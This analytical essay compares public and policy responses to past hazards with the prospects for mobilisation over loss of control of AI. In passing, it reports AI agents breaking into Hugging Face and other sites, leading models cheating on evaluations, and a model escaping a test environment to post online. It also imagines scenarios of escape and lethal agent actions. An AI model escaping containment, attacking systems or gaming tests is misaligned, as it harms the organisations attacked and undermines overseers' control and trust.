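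- **October 2025:** California passed a law on companion chatbots, which Garcia had supported. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, must remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine, and can face lawsuits from people they injure. Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations.
- **January 2026:** Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.
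- **June to October 2026:** Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reported that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in the same week as the eight suits.

Very few people did this, but a court, unlike a government facing a march of thousands, has to respond even to a single plaintiff. Garcia and the Raines also had help from people with experience. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented Garcia, had spent years suing social media companies on behalf of parents, and members of Congress had already heard from bereaved families in the long debate over children's online safety. The parents brought new evidence to an existing campaign, much as Three Mile Island brought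 new recruits to groups already fighting reactors.

### The case that this helps with loss of control

Some groups work on both children's chatbots and the risk of losing control of AI. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that advised the lawyers in the Setzer and Raine cases, also warns that companies are racing to build AI they cannot control. Encode, a group founded by students, campaigns on children's safety and co-sponsored California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. That law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, including some in which they lose control of a model.

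The best evidence that the alliance can matter comes from a fight in Congress in 2025, when Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Child-safety groups, attorneys general, musicians' organisations and AI safety campaigners all objected, and on 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who proposed removing it, had worried about protecting children and musicians. The provision would also have threatened the Californian law on powerful models.

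Officials may also apply what they learn from child-safety cases to other AI risks. California's attorney general wrote to OpenAI about children's safety after Adam Raine's death, and in November 2026 the state sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in. Both disputes concern whether a company took reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm. A government lawyer who has spent a year learning how OpenAI tests whether its products are safe for children is better prepared to ask how the company contains its agents.

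A few politicians have done the most to link data centres with loss of control over AI. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI, and nine months later he introduced the bill to ban superintelligence. Leading House Democrats also called for a moratorium on data centres after the midterms. Whatever voters' reasons for supporting them, limits on data centres could in principle slow the development of dangerous AI systems, because training and running these systems takes enormous amounts of computing power.

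### The case that it does not

Surveys show little sign that people who turn against data centres also turn against AI. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between the two Annenberg surveys, but the share expecting AI to harm the country did not change significantly (42% to 39%), and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68%. Heavy AI users were much more optimistic about AI than non-users, yet 60% of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users. If fear of AI drove the opposition, the gap in opposition between the two groups should be much wider.

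The second survey ended on 19 July, before the public knew much about the Hugging Face break-in, so it cannot show whether opponents of data centres reacted more strongly than others to the warnings in September. Demand for regulation was also already high, which left it less room to grow. Even so, Gallup's open question points the same way. Most answers were about resources, pollution, local life or money, and concerns about AI itself appeared mainly among the rest.

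Environmental groups have taken a similar approach to AI. In December 2025 more than 230 of them, including Food & Water Watch, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres. They wrote mostly about water, electricity, the climate and household bills. *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that in November 2026 more than 100 groups planned protests in 15 European countries. Jahangir interviewed organisers from Global Action Plan, Friends of the Earth Ireland and Tu Nube Seca Mi Río, a Spanish group whose name means "your cloud is drying up my river". These organisations now have staff who understand the AI industry, which may be useful later. But a company could meet most of their present demands by using clean power and less water, and still train any model it liked.

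Campaigners for children can also win without restricting the most powerful AI systems, so a company that would fight a limit on training has good reason to accept age checks. Character.AI dealt with the danger to under-18s by changing what they could do on its platform. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, agreed to back a joint ballot measure in California on young people's use of chatbots.

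Governments have found it easy to separate the issues. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws. He exempted state laws on child safety and most state rules on data centres, but not laws on powerful models. The exemptions covered the concerns of the two groups of voters most likely to complain, and AI safety campaigners lost two allies for the next fight. That suggests the alliance of July 2025 held because everyone in it faced the same threat.

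The size of the AI safety protests also suggests that opposition to data centres has not carried over much to AI safety. If each of the 843 groups opposing data centres had sent ten members to one march, it would have drawn more than 8,000 people, about eight times as many as the largest AI safety protest. The groups are spread across 49 states and most of their members have jobs, which could make a march hard to attend, but the walkout on 20 October did not require anyone to travel.

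So the help has come mostly from lawyers, legislators and a few organisations that work on several issues, and hardly at all from residents and parents. It might grow, because people who have stopped a data centre know how to run a campaign and whom to call, and such experience mattered a great deal in the older cases, but they would still need a reason to use it against a different danger.

### The eight features and the four outcomes

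| Feature | Data centres | Children's chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | Low: people expect noise and higher bills, and few expect to die | High for parents, who can imagine losing a child |
| Novelty | Moderate: an old kind of building at a new scale | High |
| Shared image | A huge windowless shed beside houses or fields | A teenager alone with a phone at night |
| Nearness | Strong as a prospect, though few opponents live near one | Very strong: the chatbot is in the child's bedroom |
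| Identifiable culprit | The developer, and the technology company behind it | Character.AI and OpenAI |
| Signal event | None nationally; each planning application starts its own dispute | Two deaths, which parents read as a warning about their own children |
| Affordable demand | Yes: refuse the permit | Yes: age limits, parental controls and the right to sue |
| Organisations | Hundreds of new local groups, later joined by environmental organisations | Lawyers and parents' groups from the campaign over social media |

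Many people were concerned about data centres and about AI's effect on children. In the Annenberg survey, 61% opposed a local data centre, and of 13 things listed, only privacy was expected to suffer more damage from AI than children's safety online. It is less certain how high a priority either issue was. Data centres became a significant issue in some election races, but few Americans name either subject when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem.

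The two campaigns differ most in how many people took part. At least tens of thousands of people must have attended hearings, joined groups or campaigned against data centres, and one petition against a project in Tennessee collected more than 500,000 signatures. The chatbot campaign needed only a few dozen families and their lawyers. Policy moved quickly in both cases, usually at the level of government that could act most easily. Councils and voters stopped data centres one site at a time, while states regulated chatbots and took their makers to court. Members of Congress held hearings and introduced bills on both subjects, but by early December 2026 the strongest measures were still local or state.

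## Which features predicted the response, and what they predict for loss of control

The campaign against data centres filled council chambers and reached state elections within about a year, though hardly anyone is frightened of data centres. Most Americans worry about losing control of AI, but the largest protest about it drew about a thousand people. Scoring every case on the same eight features and comparing the scores with the four outcomes gives some idea of what made the difference.

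### Twelve cases on one scale

In the table, Y means yes, P partly and N no. Under the four outcomes, Y means a strong response, P a limited or short-lived one, and N little or none. Genetically modified (GM) food has a row for each continent and climate change a row for each period, because people responded very differently to the same hazard. The scores are judgements, and a reader who knows one of the cases well may disagree with a few.

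| Case | Dread | New | Image | Near | Culprit | Signal event | Affordable demand | Organisations | Concern | Salience | Mobilisation | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1975–86 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | P | Y | P |
| Nuclear weapons, 1980–84 | Y | N | Y | P | Y | P | Y | Y | Y | P | Y | P |
| Ozone depletion, 1974–87 | P | Y | Y | P | Y | P | Y | P | Y | P | P | Y |
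| GM food, Europe | P | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | P | P | Y |
| GM food, United States | N | P | N | P | P | P | N | P | P | N | N | N |
| Nanotechnology | N | Y | N | P | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | N |
| Radon | N | N | N | P | N | P | N | N | N | N | N | P |
| Climate change before 2018 | P | N | P | P | P | P | N | P | Y | N | P | P |
| Climate change, 2018–19 | P | N | P | P | Y | P | P | Y | Y | N | Y | P |
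| Data centres | N | P | P | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | Y | P | Y | P |
| Children's chatbots | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | P | P |
| Loss of control of AI, 2026 | P | Y | P | N | P | P | P | P | Y | N | N | P |

People felt at least some dread in eight of the nine cases where the public was clearly concerned, all except data centres, and almost none in the other three cases. Having a shared image matched concern even more closely, since all nine cases had at least a partial one and the other three had none. But neither feature is much help in predicting action. Ozone depletion, climate change before 2018 and loss of control of AI all came with some dread and some kind of shared image, and none of them produced a mass movement.

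Four cases did: nuclear power, nuclear weapons, climate change in 2018–19 and data centres. The next table shows how many of these four, and how many of the other eight, score Y on each feature.

| Feature | Four cases with mass mobilisation | Eight other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable culprit | 4 | 3 |
| Organisations ready to carry it | 4 | 2 |
| Affordable demand | 3 | 3 |
| Dread | 2 | 1 |
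| Shared image | 2 | 3 |
| Nearness | 2 | 2 |
| Signal event | 1 | 2 |
| Novelty | 1 | 5 |

Wherever people mobilised in large numbers, they had someone to blame and an organisation to join. The campaigns over GM food in Europe and children's chatbots had both but drew no large crowds. Campaigners there found quicker routes, because a supermarket could change its suppliers and a judge had to respond to a case brought by a single bereaved mother. People seem to march mainly when they have no easier way to reach someone with the power to act.

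An affordable demand mattered more for what governments did. All six cases with a clear one led to at least some policy. The only two strong policy responses, to ozone depletion and to GM food in Europe, came where a substitute was already available, and neither needed a large demonstration.

Climate change is the clearest comparison, because the hazard was the same in 2017 and 2019. Concern was already high in 2017, and mobilisation followed within months once the culprit became clearer, the demands more specific and the organisations better suited to protest. Greta Thunberg's appearance was partly luck, though, which the table does not include.

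Loss of control scores P on six of the eight features. Its row looks much like the one for climate change before 2018, with many people worried, low salience and no movement in proportion to the worry.

### How much weight the table can bear

The most doubtful score is probably the Y for organisations in the data centre row. The feature refers to existing groups with members, money and experience of protest, but many groups fighting data centres formed only when a developer applied to build nearby. If that Y becomes a P, organisations fit only three of the four mobilised cases, the same as an affordable demand, and a clear culprit is the only feature that all four share.

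That change matters for AI. If organisations must exist beforehand, few people would be ready to respond to an AI accident in 2027. If a clear demand can create them within months, the lack of a mass membership group for AI safety is a smaller obstacle. The campaign would then mainly need something like a planning application, with a decision date and an official who could refuse it.

There are also only twelve cases, covering ten hazards, so one of the eight features may fit by luck. A column with six Ys, for example, would cover any given four cases in 28 of its 924 possible arrangements, or 3% of the time. If the columns are independent, the chance that at least one of the eight would cover the four mobilised cases by accident is about 16%.

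Bias is a worse problem than luck. Most of these hazards are in the table because they became famous, so apart from radon and, in part, nanotechnology, the many that nobody noticed are missing. Anyone who scores the hazards also knows how the public responded to each one, and a culprit is easier to identify after people have protested against it. Forecasters with a similar list of features wrongly expected nanotechnology to repeat the dispute over GM food.

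### The objection to averages

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has long argued that dread and the other psychometric scales seem to explain perceived risk very well mostly because researchers average the ratings. His *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002) explains the problem. If 75 people rate 30 hazards and researchers average the ratings, they have 30 numbers to explain, one for each hazard, and people's individual quirks cancel out. If they keep every rating, they have 2,250 numbers, which include those quirks. The psychometric model explains about 20% of the variation in perceived risk in data of this second kind, whereas studies of averages had reported 60% or more.

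Sjöberg also thinks that people probably dread something because they see it as risky, and that researchers have inferred the reverse from a correlation. He found that the original scales missed an important factor, the sense that a technology tampers with nature. In a later paper, he added that novelty matters little. This fits the table, where novelty is more common among the cases that did not mobilise people.

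The main reply is that Sjöberg's comparison changes two things at once. Researchers who stop averaging people's ratings usually also switch from asking why people fear reactors more than bicycles to asking why one person fears reactors more than her neighbour does. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, separated the two changes in a study in Santiago, Chile. Each change reduced the explained variation by a similar amount. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reported that the factors explain individual people's judgements better than critics had thought.

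So the table can fairly use averages to compare hazards, but they are a poor guide to who will protest. Only 3% of a British sample had a family link to the 2019 school strikes, and a group that small can become furious while the average stays the same.

Sjöberg also found that, for technologies over which people feel little control, support for government action depends more on the risk they see to themselves than on the risk they see to others. This may explain the public response to AI better than dread does. People usually rate a risk as larger for others than for themselves, and Americans see AI as riskier for society than for themselves. Many people would then approve of regulation when a pollster suggests it, but few would press for it.

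Sjöberg also concluded that once people accept that an accident could happen, they care about how severe it would be and hardly at all about its probability. Loss of control could cause human extinction, so it should have produced the strongest demands of all. It has not, perhaps because many people have not yet accepted that it could happen.

### A framework that cannot be wrong

The amplification framework has the opposite weakness, because it accommodates so much that critics doubt whether anyone could test it. Roger Kasperson, one of its inventors, reviews its record with Webler and colleagues in *The social amplification of risk framework* (2022). They accept that it is "not a predictive theory", but defend it as a way to organise evidence and find testable hypotheses.

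One of the studies they describe applied the framework to the American opioid crisis. It helped the researchers explain why the public response stayed muted before 2011 while the warning signs grew. They could not use it to judge whether society's response was appropriate, and they valued it more for studying history than for forecasting.

Critics also object that the framework treats the experts' estimate as correct and the public's reaction as a distortion. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* adds that the framework never settled whether the media coverage or the risk itself is amplified. Both complaints cause problems when the framework is applied to AI, because experts don't agree on a baseline. The public's reaction looks far too small compared with Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk, but researchers who regard the idea as science fiction think the reaction is far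 too large.

### When an accident changes the agenda

Political scientists who study disasters come closer to a forecast. In 1984 John Kingdon argued that policy changes when three "streams" meet. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that policymakers must recognise a problem, someone must have a workable solution, and the political mood must favour it. An accident can make policymakers recognise a problem at once, but the solution and the favourable mood usually have to exist already.

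Thomas Birkland, who compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*, narrowed Kingdon's idea of a "focusing event". *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, restates his definition. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm, or reveals possible future harm, to a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

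The 1989 wreck of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska met every condition. It was obvious where the harm had occurred, and television showed oiled animals in a wilderness. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, suggests that a spill in an industrial port would have shocked people much less. An oil pollution bill had been stuck in Congress for years until the spill ended the deadlock in 1990. School shootings also dominate the news, but they seldom change American law because each side of the gun debate already has its own account of the problem.

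DeLeo and colleagues warn that a single event usually has little effect on policy, which tends to change after several events have exposed the same failure. They also warn that a long crisis leads to relief before prevention. Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020. Nearly all of them paid for tests, wages, loans and care, and none was meant to prevent the next pandemic.

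The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face meets Birkland's definition only in part. It was sudden and suggested worse to come. But the harm fell on one company, and *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes it as limited to some internal datasets and passwords. News of the break-in also came out in stages. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, noted in Fortune (2026) that no existing policy for frontier AI would have forced the companies to tell the public or the government. OpenAI did not confirm an earlier attack, on the software service RubyGems, until September.

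One solution was already available, as Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, about two weeks before the agents began their attack. The political mood was less favourable, because the president opposes "robust regulation". Birkland holds that nobody can know how much an event mattered until its effects appear, which he expects within about two years. By that measure, it is too early to conclude before July 2028 that the break-in didn't matter.

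### Four scenarios

The table gives the likely response to four kinds of bad news about AI. "Concern" is what people would tell pollsters.

| Scenario | Concern | Mobilisation | Policy response |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control gradually, with no event | Broad but shallow, much as now | Almost none about control itself | Slow technical rules, mostly from specialists |
| Researchers find misalignment in a laboratory, with no victims | Little change | Existing campaigners only | Letters, hearings and money for testing |
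| A system escapes and its operators contain it | A few points higher for some months | Hundreds to several thousand people | Investigations and lawsuits, perhaps a reporting law |
| An incident kills people whom the news can name | A sharp rise, with high salience for weeks or months | Anything from vigils to mass marches | Binding rules within two years, aimed at the kind of system that killed |

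The prediction is firmest for gradual loss of control. When a finance ministry hands its budget to AI systems step by step, there is no event to report and nobody in particular to blame, and the change becomes harder to reverse each year. The nearest older cases are radon and climate change before 2018. Kasperson and colleagues describe research finding that the public generally plays down risks of this kind, which spread through connected systems, because they seem distant and ambiguous and because people distrust the scientists' assessments.

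Policy could still change a little. DeLeo and colleagues note that when the signs of a danger accumulate slowly, as with bird flu after 2003, there is time to prepare. Governments tend to adjust existing arrangements without removing the cause, so the likely result is a rule requiring ministries to keep some trained staff. A march of 100,000 people about dependence on AI, with no accident beforehand, would be strong evidence against the prediction. The school climate strikes show that such a march is possible, since they grew around a gradual process once it had a deadline and a leading figure.

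Several cases of AI models misbehaving in tests are already public. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* reports that the evaluator METR found cheating in at least one in six of the hardest tasks that leading models completed successfully. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that every leading model it tested had cheated or tried to. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay on AI policy, says that in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broke out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. The details appeared deep in a 244-page document, and few people noticed. The essay suggests that the July break-in may have got more attention partly because the companies themselves stressed that it mattered.

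Two older cases make this prediction less certain. The ozone hole probably hastened a treaty, and Arpad Pusztai's claims about GM potatoes led the British news, although neither had an identifiable victim. Both findings concerned products that people had at home and could easily do without. People have no such choice with an unreleased AI model, but they might with a popular children's chatbot. The prediction would be wrong if a laboratory result alone led to a binding limit on AI training within two years.

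The July 2026 incident is the main evidence of how people respond to a contained incident, but one case cannot confirm a rule drawn partly from it. Officials responded quickly. On 3 August fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, as did the leaders of a House subcommittee. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that ranks loss of control as the world's most pressing problem, reports that thirty House Democrats then sent 23 questions, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and OpenAI said its largest planned training run was on hold. Public concern changed much less. The same page cites a YouGov poll from 14 September in which half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, up from 46% in spring 2023.

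Repeated incidents could change this. 80,000 Hours also lists agents that attacked a German wiki, a gym's booking website and an Australian government healthcare site. If policy follows accumulated failures, the fifth contained incident should move legislators more than the first did. But people may instead get used to these incidents, as they have to data breaches, and the older cases don't show which is more likely.

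Three Mile Island is the strongest reason to doubt the low figure for mobilisation. The accident probably killed nobody, but it drew very large rallies. However, many people had fled their homes, and groups already opposed to reactors organised the first protests. A protest of more than 50,000 people after a contained AI incident, without an evacuation or anything comparable, would count against the prediction.

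Identifiable deaths would make the most difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, points to medicine and aviation. The United States began requiring approval before drugs could be sold only after a medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. Thalidomide led to further requirements, and air safety rules became much stricter after crashes such as the one over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The pattern has exceptions. Industry leaders supported the first American aviation law, in 1926, because they thought safety rules would help them grow. But the pattern is common enough to make the prediction about policy moderately firm.

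The rules would probably be narrow. If an AI agent disabled the ventilators in a hospital, legislators would regulate AI in hospitals long before they limited the training of powerful models, just as the deaths of two teenagers led to rules about chatbots and minors. If the deaths went on for months, much of the early legislation would probably pay for relief. The company might also blame hackers or the hospital, and if most people believed it, they would not see the incident as loss of control. Two years without any binding rule would be evidence against the prediction, and would most likely mean that the parties had come to disagree about AI as they do about guns.

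Mobilisation after deaths is the least predictable part of the four scenarios. In its June 2025 essay *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab argues that such events amplify existing movements more than they create new ones. Chernobyl supports this, since it led to mass protest in Germany and almost none in the Netherlands. The data centre groups suggest that organisations can also form quickly. Almost any turnout would be consistent with a forecast this wide, so it has little predictive value.

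### Whether AI breaks the pattern

These predictions assume that AI is similar enough to the older hazards for the comparison to hold. AI differs from them in at least three ways that could matter: people talk to it, they use it every day, and its own makers call it dangerous.

Most people learned about nuclear power from the news, but hundreds of millions have used AI directly, as a patient and polite assistant. Elke Weber's card players underrated a rare loss because most of their draws went well, and each helpful answer from a chatbot may similarly make AI feel safe. If so, predictions based on the older cases would overestimate public alarm before an AI disaster. They might also underestimate it afterwards, because Weber's players overreacted when a loss finally came.

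Polls give this idea little support so far. In the Rutgers survey of August 2026, daily users of AI were almost as likely as Americans in general to say they were worried about it. A pleasant exchange with a chatbot is also poor evidence about what hundreds of agents do unsupervised, and people seem able to distinguish between the two.

Daily use makes AI harder to give up. Sjöberg predicted in 2002 that information technology was unlikely to become stigmatised, partly because people saw it as irreplaceable, and he was right about computers. In his group's 1999 survey of Swedes, attitudes to computers were very positive even though two-fifths of respondents avoided email and the internet altogether. Reactors, spray cans and GM soya all had substitutes, but for many people AI already has none.

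The best reply is that campaigners are mostly asking for a halt to training future models. *Go mobilize*, a 2023 comparison of AI with the campaign against GM food, points out that this would leave users with the models they have. The nuclear freeze would likewise have left both arsenals in place and only stopped their growth. Users would therefore lose less than if they had to stop using AI, but someone who expects the next model to find a treatment for her illness would still lose a great deal by waiting. Voters in 1982 expected no such benefit from the next missile.

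The most unusual feature of AI risk is that the people building the technology are warning about it. DuPont disputed that its gases were dangerous, and the owner of Three Mile Island was accused of hiding the danger there. In July 2026, by contrast, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to build the means to deliberately slow AI development. Opponents of nuclear power had no comparable support from inside the industry. But this openness may also weaken the anger that moves people to act, and some Americans see the warnings as marketing.

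Some academics are sceptical for other reasons. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They searched for papers in September 2024, before agents had broken out of any company's test environment on this scale. The review is still a fair warning that the makers' authority does not settle how large the risk is.

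The AI makers' warnings have a partial precedent. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 to warn the public about it. The largest protests came 37 years later, after churches and unions had taken up a simple demand. Unlike AI executives, those scientists weren't selling the technology they warned about, so people had less reason to suspect their motives.

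*Go mobilize* named a lack of political allies as the chief obstacle to AI protest in 2023. By the end of 2026 the campaign had a senator and a congressman behind a bill to ban superintelligence, and company heads who publicly favoured a slower pace. Yet its marches had still not drawn more than about a thousand people. More than allies or expert warnings, the campaign therefore probably lacks a harm that people expect to reach them personally, a specific decision they could ask an official to refuse, and organisations with enough members to ask.
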